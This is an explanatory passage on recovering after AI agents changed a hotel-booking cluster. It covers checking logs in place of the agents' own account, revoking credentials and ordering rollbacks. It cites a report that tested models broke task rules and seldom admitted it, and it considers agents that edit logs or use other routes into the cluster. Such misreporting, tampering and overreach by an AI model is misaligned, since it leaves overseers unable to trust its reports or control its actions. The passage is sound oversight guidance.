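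The next step is to list what the agents changed, using the gateway and cluster logs instead of the agents' own account. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five models AISI tested broke the rules of their tasks and, when asked, admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time. The logs are useful only if the agents cannot edit them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes records that reveal any tampering, but the design has not yet been fully tested with live agents.

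The engineer then revokes the agents' credentials, because an agent with another way into the cluster could bypass the frozen gateway. The engineer also replaces any password or token the agents could have read, such as one in a backup file. If new changes appear in the logs after the freeze, the engineer revokes credentials before finishing the list. Engineers keep their own access if the agents have separate identities.

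Revoking an agent's access can also disable an undo that runs under its account, so the engineer needs an account with permission to restore the old settings. Reverse scripts like those of Lyu and colleagues can run without the agent, but the engineer should copy the data the scripts depend on before closing the agents' sessions, in case the software deletes it.

The last step is to decide what to undo:

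| Time | Change in the log | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2:12 | `reservation` goes from three copies to five | Return to three copies now |
| 2:20 | `reservation` goes from five copies to eight | Covered by the return to three copies |
| 2:27 | The database's connection limit goes from 200 to 500 | Restore 200 once the extra copies have stopped |
| 2:33 | `profile` goes from `hotel:40` to `hotel:39` | Leave it until bookings work, then restore `hotel:40` |
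| 2:41 | 12 guests whose bookings timed out receive refunds | Keep the refunds and check whether any of the bookings went through |

The engineer removes the extra copies first because they add load to a database that is already slow. Undoing everything in reverse order would restore the connection limit while eight copies were still running, and they would compete for 200 connections, as they did just before 2:27. The engineer can change the order because the two settings are independent. The older version of `profile` is harmless, and changing it now would make it harder to tell which step had helped.

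Restoring the settings does not reverse the refunds. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo's consequences as well as its commands. If a refunded booking did go through, the hotel has a guest who has not paid, and someone has to contact them.

Once `reservation` is back to three copies and the old connection limit is in place, the system is roughly as the agents found it at 2:10, and the engineer can look for the original fault. The agents can help, but they should not get their write access back until someone knows why they kept adding copies.
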